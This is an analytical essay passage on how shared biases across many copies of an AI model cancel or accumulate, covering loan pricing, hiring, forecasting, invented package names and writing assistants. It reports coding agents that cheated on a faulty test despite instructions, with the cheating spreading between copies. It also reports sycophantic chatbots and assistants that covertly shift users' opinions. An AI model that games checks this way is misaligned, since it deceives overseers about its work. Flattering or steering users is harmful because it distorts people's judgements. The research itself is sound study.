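Companies often fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own examples. This changes the weights, so two banks that fine-tune the same model no longer run exact copies. Their versions resemble the judges, because each keeps some of the original's errors and adds new ones. New errors that are unrelated from bank to bank will largely cancel in the total. Only measurement can show how much of a particular bias survives fine-tuning. A bank that fine-tuned its model on correct prices might remove the $50 overcharge but leave the model's other tendencies unchanged.

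Memory is less of a problem if it consists of notes on earlier conversations with the same user. A single agent serving that user would collect similar notes, so they are part of the setting. But the notes can make a chance error last, because once recorded it may influence every later answer. OpenAI found that user memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so in general.

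Copies of a model can also be told to argue opposite sides. *Different senses in which two AIs can be "the same"* observes that people call two AI debaters different because training rewards them differently, but could also call them the same because their prompts look similar or because they started from the same weights. Begin and colleagues told some of their Llama copies to work out the truth and bet against it. The errors of these copies had a correlation of −0.33 with those of honest copies. The errors of two honest copies had a correlation of about 0.70, so simply reversing the answers would have given about −0.70. The contrary copies must therefore have followed the instruction inconsistently or reasoned differently because of it.

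Copies told to argue opposite sides can still count as one agent, just as one barrister may prosecute one week and defend the next. The instructions are part of the agent's situation, and one agent given both sets would produce both kinds of argument. It would have no overall bias toward either side, but it might have other biases that appear on both, such as trusting eyewitnesses too much.

### When errors become more random

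In the experiments so far, copies shared most of their error. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to think copies will share less of it as their tasks get harder. It examines whether AI systems fail by consistently pursuing the wrong aim or by behaving inconsistently. The researchers put each question at least 30 times to models current in the summer of 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini. They split the error on each question into squared bias, which comes from the model's typical answer, and variance, which comes from the scatter around it. They call the fraction of error that is variance "error-incoherence".

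This fraction rose with the length of the reasoning on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. It also rose with length among answers to the same question. When Hägele and colleagues split each question's answers at the median length, the longer answers were more scattered than the shorter ones and about equally accurate.

So if models reason longer about harder problems, a million copies might resemble Galton's crowd more than the single butcher. Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author of the study, drew a similar conclusion in a reply to critics, writing that when a model pursues a goal its training did not aim at, that goal "will not be self consistent across instances".

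The problem with this objection is that the fraction of error that is random does not determine the size of the bias. The loan model has a squared bias of 2,500 and a private variance of 4,000,000, so 99.94 percent of its squared error is random. By this measure it is almost completely incoherent, yet over a million loans its bias still far outweighs its noise. Doubling the private errors would double the noise and leave the overcharge unchanged. RobertM makes a similar point in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, using an imaginary model whose variance is a thousand times its bias. As premise 2 predicts, Hägele and colleagues found that when they pooled up to 32 answers from o4-mini, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers and the bias did not change.

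A higher random fraction of error would weaken the case against copied models if it came with less bias, and there are signs of this. In the Qwen3 family, both bias and random error shrank as the models got larger, and on the hardest questions the bias shrank faster. A larger model could therefore have a higher random fraction and do less harm in total. The benefit would come from the smaller bias, which cannot be inferred from the fraction alone.

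The cause of the trend is also in doubt. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that a long chain of reasoning can make more of the possible answers look plausible than a short one. The scatter would then come from the questions rather than the models, and might not appear in other kinds of work.

The study could not measure the average bias b. Squaring the bias on each question removes its sign, so a model that overprices every loan by $50 gets the same score as one that overprices half of them by $50 and underprices the other half by $50. Only the first model's errors build up when the loans are added together. The method also needs a correct answer to compare against, so on open-ended safety questions Hägele and colleagues could measure how much the answers varied but not how biased they were. They acknowledge in a summary for general readers that this limits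 what they can establish about open-ended goals and hidden objectives.

Another gap concerns errors that training itself rewards. Hägele and colleagues believe their tasks contained few such errors, but worry that these could dominate as other errors shrink. Sohl-Dickstein also makes an exception for a model trained directly toward the wrong goal. The sycophantic GPT-4o comes close to that exception. Training on user ratings had rewarded agreeable answers, and the model was sycophantic consistently enough that OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

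### Errors that spread from copy to copy

Copies can also start making similar errors because they influence one another. The definition then fails, because a single agent working alone in each setting would not produce the same total.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied cheating among AI agents that write software. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct program could pass, and was told not to trick the test. Most of the 17 experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. When its copies worked alone, 7 percent cheated. In groups, cheating spread without any change to the weights. In teams that shared a record of their work, 94 percent of the agents cheated after seeing that the automatic check had accepted a teammate's cheat, compared with 4 percent of those who had seen only honest work. In networks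 of 256 agents with one planted cheater, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others.

Some of the cheating did fit the definition. A third of the team members cheated in the first round, before there was any teammate's work to see. Vaid traced this to a sentence in their instructions saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Of the agents that worked alone and received this sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team members who had an empty record and did not receive it. The sentence led many copies to cheat even though they had no contact with one another.

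The two causes call for different remedies. Separate workspaces would have prevented the spread through the shared record, but they would do nothing about an instruction that every copy receives or a loan model's $50 bias. In one experiment, where the record did not label the cheat as accepted, a warning from an honest teammate reduced the number of cheaters from 54 to 18 out of 84.

Contact can also leave a lasting difference between copies. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70 percent cheated on a new problem later in the same conversation, compared with 32 percent of those whose first record was empty. When a fresh copy took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 percent. Vaid's results come from a single type of task, and in most experiments the first cheat was planted. The results also depend on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it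 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

A group of copies can acquire a bias that no copy has alone. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) studies a game in which two randomly chosen copies of a model each pick one of two words. Both gain points if the words match and lose points if they differ, and each copy remembers its last five rounds. To study large groups, the researchers worked out how likely the model was to pick each word after every possible history, then used those probabilities to simulate the games.

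Copies of GPT-4o that had to choose between "White" and "African" began with no preference. Groups of three settled on "African" 60 percent of the time, groups of ten 72 percent, groups of a hundred 98 percent, and groups of a thousand almost always. Llama copies started with a preference for "straight" over "gay", but the preference reversed in groups of six or more. Neither word in a pair was correct, and any copy could interact with any other, so the game is very different from lending decisions at a bank.

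In nearly every combination of model and word pair, groups above a certain size always settled on the same word. That size ranged from two copies to about ten thousand. If a company ran a thousand separate groups of a thousand GPT-4o copies each, practically all of the groups would choose "African". Because the groups would behave alike, together they would meet the definition of one biased agent, even though a test of any single copy would have found no bias.

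## Which biases add up across settings and which cancel

The reverse of what happened in the word game can also happen. A bias that shows up in every test of a single copy may cancel out in the total because it points in opposite directions in different deployments. Premise 4 rules this out by assuming that the shared error keeps its sign.

A bias can add up across settings even if its sign varies. Suppose a model's average bias differs from bank to bank, with a mean of $10 per loan and a standard deviation of $50, so it undercharges at many banks. If the banks make equal numbers of loans and their differences from the mean are unrelated, the $10 mean typically outweighs these differences once there are more than 25 banks. This is the same calculation that gave 1,600 offers for the $50 bias.

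A bias adds up across settings unless it averages out to zero, and whether it does depends on what sets its direction. The direction may be fixed, or it may depend on how a case is presented, what the user thinks, or which side of a deal the copy is advising. Even a bias that leaves the total unchanged can spread people's results further apart or harm particular individuals.

### A fixed direction

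The loan model's bias of a tenth of a point always goes in the same direction, as does a forecasting model's lean towards "yes". Such a bias adds up in the total. It usually leaves the spread of rates unchanged, but if it affects only some groups, it creates a gap between them.

Hiring experiments measure bias by giving a model applications that differ only in signs of the applicant's identity. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) asked 14 models whether to invite candidates to a phone interview. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of invented candidates for real US job postings. The candidates in each pair had the same education and work history, but one had a name typical of Black Americans and the other a name typical of white Americans. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only model from 2023, invited candidates with white names 2.12 percentage points more often than those with Black names.

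That gap is a net figure. The model invited only the candidate with the white name in 953 pairs, and only the candidate with the Black name in 443. These partly cancel, leaving a difference of 510, but in all 1,396 pairs a candidate lost an interview because of a name. For Llama 3.1 8B, the name changed the decision in 15 percent of pairs, although the gap was only 3.01 points. The models ran at temperature zero, so other copies would mostly have repeated these decisions.

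Llama favoured Black names. Of the 13 models released in 2024 or later, seven clearly favoured Black names (by 0.6 to 3.0 points), two did so more weakly and four had no detectable gap. The gender gap also reversed. GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the twelve later models with results on gender favoured women, by up to 5.80 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, had no detectable gap on race or gender.

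The direction of a bias is fixed only for a given model. If every employer used GPT-3.5 Turbo, its bias would add up across the whole labour market. If half used it and half used Llama 3.1 8B, with similar applicants, the two biases would largely cancel and leave a gap of about 0.4 points in favour of Black names. An employer that switched from one model to the other would reverse the direction of its own gap.

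The direction of a bias can also depend on what the employer asks the model. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, made twelve versions of each of 2,484 anonymous résumés, one for every combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups, without changing the work history, education or skills. Five models estimated a salary for every version, once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was 1.0 to 2.8 percent higher for men. GPT-4o-mini, as a recruiter, estimated salaries that were $899 higher for men on average.

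The two experiments together suggest that an employer could invite more women to interview and then offer them less. The comparison is loose because Keita and colleagues also varied some of the wording in the résumés, so the cues differed. But even if one company had both biases, one would not make up for the other, because a man who gets no interview gains nothing from a higher offer to another man.

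A group's average score can hide opposite biases within the group. Keita and colleagues cite earlier work by An and colleagues in which a GPT model scored about 361,000 résumés and gave women higher scores but Black men lower ones. In *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), the effects on résumé ratings varied with the platform, the type of résumé and the combination of race and gender. If a model adds two points to every Black woman's score and takes two from every Black man's, an audit that compares only Black and white applicants may find no gap.

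### Different agents with the same lean

Decision-makers' biases can add up even when they are not identical. If the thousand loan officers had all leaned the same way, some a little and others a lot, their decisions as a whole would still have been biased by their average lean.

A simulation by researchers at the Spanish bank Santander, de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero (2026), in *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory*, has this structure. Its 200 automated credit agents assess two groups of applicants who are equally likely to repay. One group has "thin files", meaning short credit histories, so the agents' estimates of their creditworthiness are less certain. In the formal example that accompanies the simulation, each agent subtracts a safety margin for uncertainty:

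score = estimate − λ × uncertainty

Here λ is the agent's caution. Suppose an agent with λ = 0.3 estimates the creditworthiness of two applicants at 0.60 each, but one has an ordinary file and the other a thin one. The simulation sets uncertainty at 0.30 for ordinary files and 0.65 for thin ones, so the applicants score 0.51 and 0.405. If the agent approves everyone who scores above 0.45, it accepts the applicant with the ordinary file and refuses the one with the thin file.

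The agent still passes its own fairness check, because the check only tests whether applicants with the same score get the same decision, and these two have different scores. Across 200 agents, the random errors in the estimates tend to cancel. The agents' safety margins vary in size, but none is negative in the formal example, so they all count against people with thin files.

Over 400 steps, the difference between the two groups' approval rates grew from 5 to 41 percentage points, and no agent ever failed its check. This growth is weak evidence about real lenders, because the simulation's settings made the agents more cautious at every step. But the formula implies a gap even without those settings. In another version, a monitor compared the groups' approval rates and restricted the most cautious agents whenever the difference exceeded 5 points. The difference then stayed at 5.2 points,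 but the monitor had exact information about who belonged to which group, which a real lender may not have.

### A direction that follows the presentation

Part of the gap in estimated salary between men and women came from wording. In the résumés that Keita and colleagues built, a woman might be an "understanding" professional and "people manager", and the matching man a "technical" professional and "technical lead". They then varied these descriptions separately from the name, title and pronouns on 300 résumés, testing four models as both recruiter and senior expert. The masculine wording raised the estimate in all eight combinations of model and role. The male name, title and pronouns raised it for three models as recruiter but only one as senior expert. Where the name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect, they accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the gap.

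If men and women used each kind of wording equally often, its effect would cancel between the sexes, but people managers of both sexes would still get lower estimates than technical leads with the same record. If women or their referees more often use the wording that lowers the estimate, the bias lowers women's estimates more than men's on average. Keita and colleagues deliberately chose stereotyped wording, so the size of this effect may differ in real applications, depending on how people actually write.

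A bias towards the first item in a list can also cancel or add up, depending on how the list is ordered. Developers and contest organisers sometimes have a model judge which of two answers is better. Suppose the model picks the first of two equally good essays 55 percent of the time. If software shuffles the order, each author is equally likely to be listed first, and the bias cancels out in the overall results. If the order is alphabetical, the bias always favours Adams over Young. Over a million such comparisons, the authors listed first would win about 100,000 more than those listed second.

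Asking more copies makes the bias toward the first essay worse if they all see the same order. If each copy has an independent 55 percent chance of picking the first essay, a majority of 1,001 copies will pick it more than 99.9 percent of the time. It is better to show a second copy the essays in reverse order and call the result a tie if the two verdicts disagree. Randomizing the order evens out the bias across authors on average, but it doesn't help an author whose essay was shown second and lost.

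### A direction that follows the user

In a hypothetical town, residents rate a proposed airport from −10 (firmly against) to +10 (firmly in favour). Half are at −5 and half at +5. They all consult copies of a sycophantic model that moves each user 10 percent further in the direction they already lean.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Opponents | −5 | −5.5 |
| Supporters | +5 | +5.5 |
| Mean opinion | 0 | 0 |
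| Standard deviation | 5 | 5.5 |
| Distance between the camps | 10 | 11 |

Sycophancy leaves the mean at 0 but moves the camps further apart. A fixed bias of half a point in favour of the airport would instead raise the mean to 0.5 and leave the standard deviation at 5. Tracking only the average opinion would therefore reveal the fixed bias but not the sycophancy.

The shifts cancel in the mean only because residents are evenly split. If 60 percent were supporters, the model would raise the mean from +1 to +1.1, exaggerating the majority's lead in average opinion. A referendum would still have the same result, because nobody would change sides. The effect is much larger at the extremes. If opinions followed a normal distribution around zero, and only people more than two of the original standard deviations from zero joined protests, a 10 percent change in each person's opinion would raise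 the share of protesters from 4.6 to 6.9 percent, an increase of about half.

This arithmetic assumes that sycophantic advice pushes people further in the direction they already lean. Conlon and Schwardmann's *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) tested that assumption on 1,510 Americans. Each participant made ten of thirty decisions, such as how to invest money, how much to give to a stranger or what a taxpayer owes. They first stated which way they were leaning. Then, before deciding, some talked for a few minutes with an ordinary chatbot, some talked with one instructed to be more supportive, and some did not use a chatbot.

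The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, in that 62 percent of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning. Yet it brought people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together, which is about a fifth of the distance between the groups without a chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, and 82 percent had expected the groups to move apart.

The group leaning towards higher answers moved down by 0.11 standard deviations, and the group leaning towards lower answers moved up by 0.10. The mean over all the tasks therefore barely moved, as in the airport example, though shifts in single tasks can cancel out in a pooled mean. The gap between the groups narrowed, whereas in the airport example it widened.

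Conlon and Schwardmann think that people learned from the facts and counterarguments the chatbot included, and discounted its agreement because they expected it. On questions with a correct answer, talking to the ordinary chatbot made people more accurate. The more supportive chatbot, 77 percent of whose considerations favoured the user's leaning, left the groups about as far apart as they were without any chatbot. Its extra sycophancy kept them about 0.18 standard deviations further apart than the ordinary chatbot did, but the information in its answers offset this effect.

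The result may not hold for every kind of opinion. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites an experiment in which conversations with sycophantic AI made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. Long-held political attitudes may respond differently from choices that are new to people. Also, conversations of at most four minutes cannot show what months of agreement would do.

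The direction of models' bias is less uncertain. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies, including several current in September 2026. On average, every model raised more considerations in support of the user than against, with no clear trend after 2024. A bank or newspaper that changed its supplier would probably still have a model that leaned toward whichever side the user was on.

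### Advice to both sides

The same model may advise both people in a dispute. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) used 1,000 disputes from an internet forum where people ask strangers whether they behaved badly. Each dispute had two versions, one from each party's point of view, and the forum had blamed only one party. The study asked four models to say, without giving reasons, whether the writer was at fault.

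In their consumer apps, the models often found neither party at fault. Gemini 3 Flash did so in 21 percent of quarrels, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 38 percent, DeepSeek-V4-Flash in 43 percent and ChatGPT-5.3 in about 45 percent. Little of this was chance, because when Klem and Peters repeated each test in a fresh conversation, all three results agreed for 91 percent of model-quarrel pairs. Some quarrels may have had no guilty party, and the forum's verdict is only its members' opinion.

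When an AI model tells both people in a quarrel that they did nothing wrong, neither gains an advantage over the other, so the biases in their favor cancel. But every such quarrel adds to the number of people who have been told this, which can make quarrels harder to settle. Conlon and Schwardmann describe an experiment by Cheng, Lee and colleagues in which people who talked to a sycophantic AI were less willing to repair a conflict than people who talked to one with the opposite instructions.

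The size of this bias varied greatly between deployments. Klem and Peters also tested the models through the companies' interfaces for software developers. There, Gemini cleared both parties in 11 percent of quarrels, ChatGPT in 20 percent and Claude in 22 percent, each about half the rate in its app, or less. DeepSeek did so in 82 percent, nearly twice the rate in its app. We cannot tell from the experiment which features of the apps made the difference. For premise 4, the direction of this bias seems more dependable than its size, and a test result from one deployment may be far off for another.

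In a negotiation, this kind of advice can prevent some sales without changing the price of the others. Suppose a buyer would pay up to $10,300 for a used car, the seller would accept $9,700, and they would normally split the difference at $10,000. A model that flatters both persuades the buyer to pay at most $9,900 and the seller to hold out for $10,100. The midpoint is still $10,000, but no price is now acceptable to both. If the model shifted every buyer's and seller's limit by $400 in this way, sales with less than $800 between the original limits would fail, and the rest would go through at the same price as before.

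A fixed bias has the opposite effect on the same market. If the model values every car $400 too high and both buyers and sellers believe it, their price limits all rise by $400. The number of sales stays the same, but each car sells for $400 more. Buyers as a group lose exactly what sellers gain, so the bias cancels only in the combined total for both groups.

### Errors without an opposite

Some errors cannot cancel because they are neither positive nor negative. For example, models that write code sometimes invent names for packages, the ready-made code that programmers install by name from public registries, and one wrong name does not correct another. An attacker can register an invented name and publish malicious code under it, which the next programmer to follow the model's suggestion would install. The danger depends on how often copies of the model invent the same name.

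Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, collected 576,000 pieces of code from 16 models and found that almost a fifth of the packages named in the code did not exist. To test whether the errors were random, they reran 500 prompts that had produced an invented name, ten times each on the same model. The same name came back all ten times for 43 percent of the prompts and never for 39 percent. In the terms used for the loan model, the names that always returned are close to pure shared case error, and the ones that never did are close to pure private error.

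When a thousand copies of a model invent the same software package name, an attacker can reach every user by registering that one name instead of a thousand different ones. Different models invent the same name less often. Spracklen and colleagues found that 81 percent of the invented names came from only one of the models they compared.

However, the invented package names that models do share come up often. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same prompts to five newer models. Between 3.6 and 5.0 percent of the packages each model named did not exist. The models invented 2,282 different names in total. Fewer than 5 percent of these, 104 names, were invented by all five models, but they accounted for about 42 percent of the times a model used an invented name.

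Attackers have made little use of this so far. Within about six months, someone had registered 25 of the 2,282 names, and Churilov confirmed malware in only one case. The models also suggested at least 23 other names that had belonged to malicious packages, which the registries had already removed.

### The types compared

The table lists what each kind of bias does when many copies of a model work in many settings.

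| Type of bias | What sets its sign | What cancels | What builds up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed lean towards a group, product or answer | The model and the task | Nothing in the total, unless other models lean the other way | The net total, and any gap between groups |
| Leans of different sizes but the same sign | Something all the agents have in common, such as caution | Random errors and differences between agents | The average lean |
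| Following the presentation | Order or wording | The advantage of any group, if presentation is unrelated to group | The advantage of whoever regularly gets the favourable place or wording |
| Following the user | The view the user already holds | The shift in the mean, if users are evenly split | The distance between camps, unless information in the answers outweighs it |
| Flattering both sides of a dealing | Which party is asking | The advantage of one side over the other | Failed deals and unsettled quarrels |
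| Invented names | No sign | Nothing | The number of errors, and the number of people one attacker can reach |

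## Whether a model's error reaches the final decision

The totals so far count what copies of a model produce. Premise 5 is that people and institutions act on these outputs without correcting the error. If officers correct some of the draft offers, or if half the bank's branches never use the model, borrowers pay less than the full overcharge.

### Share, pass-through and bias

Three numbers determine how far a model moves a population's average decision:

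shift = share of people using the model × pass-through × bias

Pass-through is the fraction of the model's error that remains in a person's final decision. Suppose a model overestimates the chance that building projects will finish on time by 7 percentage points. If 30 percent of project managers consult it and move 40 percent of the way from their own estimate to the model's, the average estimate among all managers rises by 0.30 × 0.40 × 7 = 0.84 percentage points.

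A low pass-through shrinks the bias but does not make it average out. With the same share and pass-through, the loan model's $50 bias becomes $6 per loan, or $6 million over a million loans. If random errors still have a standard deviation of $2,000 per loan, their total over those million loans is typically about $2 million. The total bias exceeds the typical total random error after about 111,000 loans, compared with 1,600 at the full $50.

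The formula assumes that people would have been right on average without the model. If they have their own bias, the model moves them only by the difference between the two biases. Managers who were already 7 points too optimistic would stay that way.

### Forecasters before and after ChatGPT

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Theodor Spiro looked for such a shift on Metaculus, a website where people estimate the probability of future events. The site combines their estimates into a community forecast and later records what happened.

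Spiro first measured the models' bias by putting 568 yes-or-no questions, all resolved between 2019 and 2025, to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. All three leaned towards "yes", with probabilities that were too high by 0.07 for Claude, 0.12 for GPT-4o and 0.14 for Gemini. The correlation of 0.77 between the models' errors, mentioned earlier, is the average for the three pairs of models, whose correlations ranged from 0.74 to 0.82.

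The lean is more informative than the correlation, because the way Spiro calculated errors raises the correlation. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no, so when an unlikely event happens, every forecaster has a large error in the same direction. Suppose two people pick probabilities at random, independently of each other, with a standard deviation of 0.2. If half the questions resolve as yes, their errors will have a correlation of about 0.86. The correlation of 0.77 is therefore not enough to show that the models reason alike. Multiple-choice tests are a better way to check, because two models can choose different wrong answers.

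The models may also have learned some of the outcomes in training. Spiro flagged 154 questions that all three models answered correctly and with near certainty. With those questions excluded, the mean correlation was 0.78. This filter misses outcomes that only one model had learned, and it also removes questions that were just easy. Spiro argues that leaked answers make a model more accurate, so the true lean is probably at least as large as the measured one.

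To test whether the models had influenced people, Spiro used 179 questions that opened before June 2022 and resolved after June 2023. For each question, Spiro compared the last community forecast before November 2022, the month OpenAI launched ChatGPT, with the first one after 1 February 2023. The forecasts had moved towards the models' answers, with a correlation of 0.20, but people and models could both have been approaching the truth. After allowing for the eventual outcome, Spiro estimated that the community had moved 2.3 percent of the way towards the models' forecasts (β = 0.023, p = 0.36), which is too little to distinguish from no movement.

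This β corresponds to share × pass-through in the formula. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from −0.027 to 0.073, which excludes the project managers' product of 0.12, so influence that large looks unlikely here. But the second reading came only two months after the launch, when few forecasters may have been using ChatGPT. The calculation also substitutes later models' answers for the ones ChatGPT gave in early 2023, and the later models' training data may have included the outcomes. And because the community forecast is a median, a minority who copied a chatbot might barely move it.

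The study could easily have missed a smaller influence. If the true effect were as large as the estimate, a study of this size would have had only a 23 percent chance of detecting it. Spiro suggests that about 500 questions would give an 80 percent chance, but the number needed is closer to 1,300, because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions.

Spiro's third test compared biases by topic. If people were copying models, they should increasingly overestimate the same kinds of event as the models. Before ChatGPT, the correlation between human and model biases across five topics was 0.87. On technology, for example, people overestimated by 0.250 and the models by 0.249. Afterwards the correlation was −0.28. This change could well be chance, because there were only five topics and about 60 questions in the later period, including eight on technology and six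 on health. The earlier correlation was just short of the usual threshold for significance, but it fits Spiro's suggestion that models learned their biases from human writing. Where they did, following a model changes the average decision little, though a person who consults it loses a chance to hear a different view.

Metaculus forecasters also had good reason to ignore these models. The community's forecasts had a mean squared error of 0.084, compared with 0.161 for the best of the three models. Forecasting systems have since improved. Professional forecasters easily beat a team of the best bots in the second quarter of 2025, but in spring 2026 Metaculus found no statistically clear difference between the two teams. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several systems matched elite human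 forecasters, although its human forecasts dated from 2024 and the comparison required extrapolation.

People have more reason to follow an accurate forecaster, so the share of users and the pass-through have probably both risen since early 2023. The bias may have changed too. *OptimismBench* (2026) tested 16 models for a tendency to favour good outcomes over bad ones in their probability estimates. Fourteen leaned optimistic, and Anthropic's two frontier models leaned pessimistic. An optimistic lean differs from a lean towards "yes", since the event in question may be bad.

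### Words that survive editing

Scientific papers show that a model's habits can get past authors, referees and editors. *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 15 million biomedical abstracts from 2010 to 2024. Certain style words suddenly became more common after LLMs appeared. The paper used this excess to calculate that authors had used an LLM on at least 13.5 percent of the 2024 abstracts.

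That figure is a minimum, and two of the same researchers have since improved the method with a new co-author. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, start from the fact that the frequency of a word is a mixture:

q = (1 − a) × h + a × m

Here q is the fraction of all texts that contain the word, a is the fraction written or edited with an LLM, and h and m are the fractions of human and LLM-assisted texts that contain it. The trend from 2018 to 2022 gives an estimate of h, but m is unknown. Because m cannot exceed 1, a must be at least (q − h)/(1 − h). In December 2025, "these" appeared in 50 percent of abstracts, compared with an expected 33 percent, so at least 0.17/0.67, or 25 percent, of abstracts were LLM-assisted. With a large set of such words, nearly every LLM-assisted text contains at least one, so m is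 close to 1 and the minimum becomes a usable estimate of a.

By this method, 89 percent of full papers showed signs of LLM use in December 2025. When Holzwarth and colleagues compared passages of equal length, they estimated 68 percent for discussion sections and 32 percent for methods sections. The estimates depend on the assumption that human vocabulary would have followed its earlier trend, but people may have picked up words from chatbots or begun to avoid those words.

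The share of users in the formula is therefore very high in this field, and small biases in wording appear in many published papers. This does not show that the papers' conclusions have changed, because an author has much more reason to correct a wrong dose than to delete a harmless "these".

### Writing assistants and their users' opinions

Experiments with writing assistants come closer to measuring decisions, because they measure what people think afterwards. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant configured to argue one side. The assistant affected both the opinions in their posts and their answers to a later survey.

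Newer experiments by Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, with 2,582 participants, found the same effect on other topics. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the first experiment, in which the assistant suggested phrases of about 24 words in favour of standardized testing. On a five-point scale, its users ended up nearly half a point closer to that position than people who wrote without help. The shift was larger than in a group who read the assistant's arguments as a list before writing, and it appeared even among the roughly 30 percent of users who accepted no suggestions.

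In the second experiment, participants gave their opinions weeks in advance on the death penalty, voting by felons, genetically modified organisms and fracking. The opinions of those who saw the assistant's suggestions again moved towards its side, while the control group's did not. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, about three quarters of the people who received suggestions called them reasonable and balanced.

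If users would otherwise have averaged 3 on the scale and the assistant argued for a 5, a half-point shift is a pass-through of about a quarter of the two-point gap. The pass-through could be lower outside the laboratory. *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024) cautions that paid participants may care less than ordinary users whether the text matches what they mean. The experiments also measured opinions only shortly after the writing, and the researchers had deliberately made the assistants one-sided.

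In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (2026), Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues tested assistants with no such instructions. In their main study, 1,501 British adults wrote paragraphs on political questions and then received versions from Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT, which they could edit until the text reflected their opinion. Participants edited only 23 percent of these versions, mostly lightly, and preferred the AI version to their own 63 percent of the time.

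Other people then rated the paragraphs without knowing who or what had written them. On scales of 0 to 100, the AI versions made their writers seem 7.8 points more confident, 9.6 points more optimistic and 4.5 points more extreme. The three models never had clear effects in opposite directions. Greater optimism is a shift in the same direction whatever the writer's view, while greater extremity makes each writer appear further toward the side they already took, like the sycophancy in the airport example.

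The text also affected readers. In a later experiment with 7,996 people, AI-written paragraphs moved readers' opinions 1.4 points further towards the paragraph's position than human-written ones did. The extra shift came from the paragraphs that differed most from how the writer had originally come across, and there was no clear effect where the difference was small. The bias can therefore reach people who never use a model, and the formula's share of users doesn't count them.

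### What raises and lowers pass-through

All of a model's error reaches the final decision (a pass-through of 1) when software carries out the model's output automatically, as when a bank's system sends offers or a fund trades on a model's signal without human review. When a person makes the decision, pass-through depends partly on how much of the work the model does. In Röttger and colleagues' main study, the average distortion was 10.5 points when the model received only the writer's agreement score, and 4.8 points when it rewrote a full paragraph.

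An AI model's influence also depends on how prominently its output appears. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) describes an experiment in which 2,004 people saw mock search results. The summaries moved people's attitudes towards the stance they took, and had a larger effect at the top of the page than in the middle. Suggestions that appear while someone is typing are even harder to set aside. *Reactive Writers* (2026) concludes from interviews with users that people attend to a suggestion, elaborate on it and add their own experiences, so that its framing becomes part of their reasoning.

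Forming an opinion before seeing an AI's answer does not fully protect people from its errors. In an experiment from *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a set of twelve faces looked more sad or more happy, and then saw a biased AI's answer. They changed their own answer in about 33 percent of the trials where the AI disagreed with them, and in 0.3 percent of those where it agreed.

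AI models tend to influence people more when those people have less skill or confidence. In Röttger and colleagues' study, the AI version raised apparent confidence by 18.3 points for writers whose own paragraphs made them seem unusually unconfident, compared with 2.6 points for those who already seemed very confident. Experts can be influenced too. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) cites a case study of clinicians whose own decisions changed after repeated exposure to a model's predictions.

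Vicente and Matute's experiments test whether warnings help. In the first, 175 students classified images of invented tissue samples by whether they had more dark or light cells, which the students could do well unaided. A simulated AI gave advice that was always wrong for one type of sample. Students who knew nothing about its accuracy misclassified 29 percent of those samples. Students who had read that 20 percent of the advice was wrong misclassified 13 percent, and those who had read that 80 percent was correct misclassified 20 percent. The benefit of the warning was statistically clear only in the second half of the assisted trials. In a later experiment, students with the AI still made more errors than students without it.

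Warnings made no detectable difference in Williams-Ceci's second experiment, and Röttger and colleagues' disclaimers did not lead people to edit more. These results may differ from the students' because the students could check each piece of advice against a visible right answer, which someone writing about the death penalty cannot do. But a warning can also reduce the influence of political arguments. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT tried to persuade 2,144 Americans of views that most academic economists hold. It was less persuasive when people had read that its training data favoured the party they opposed. So a warning that lowers pass-through can weaken good advice as well as bad.

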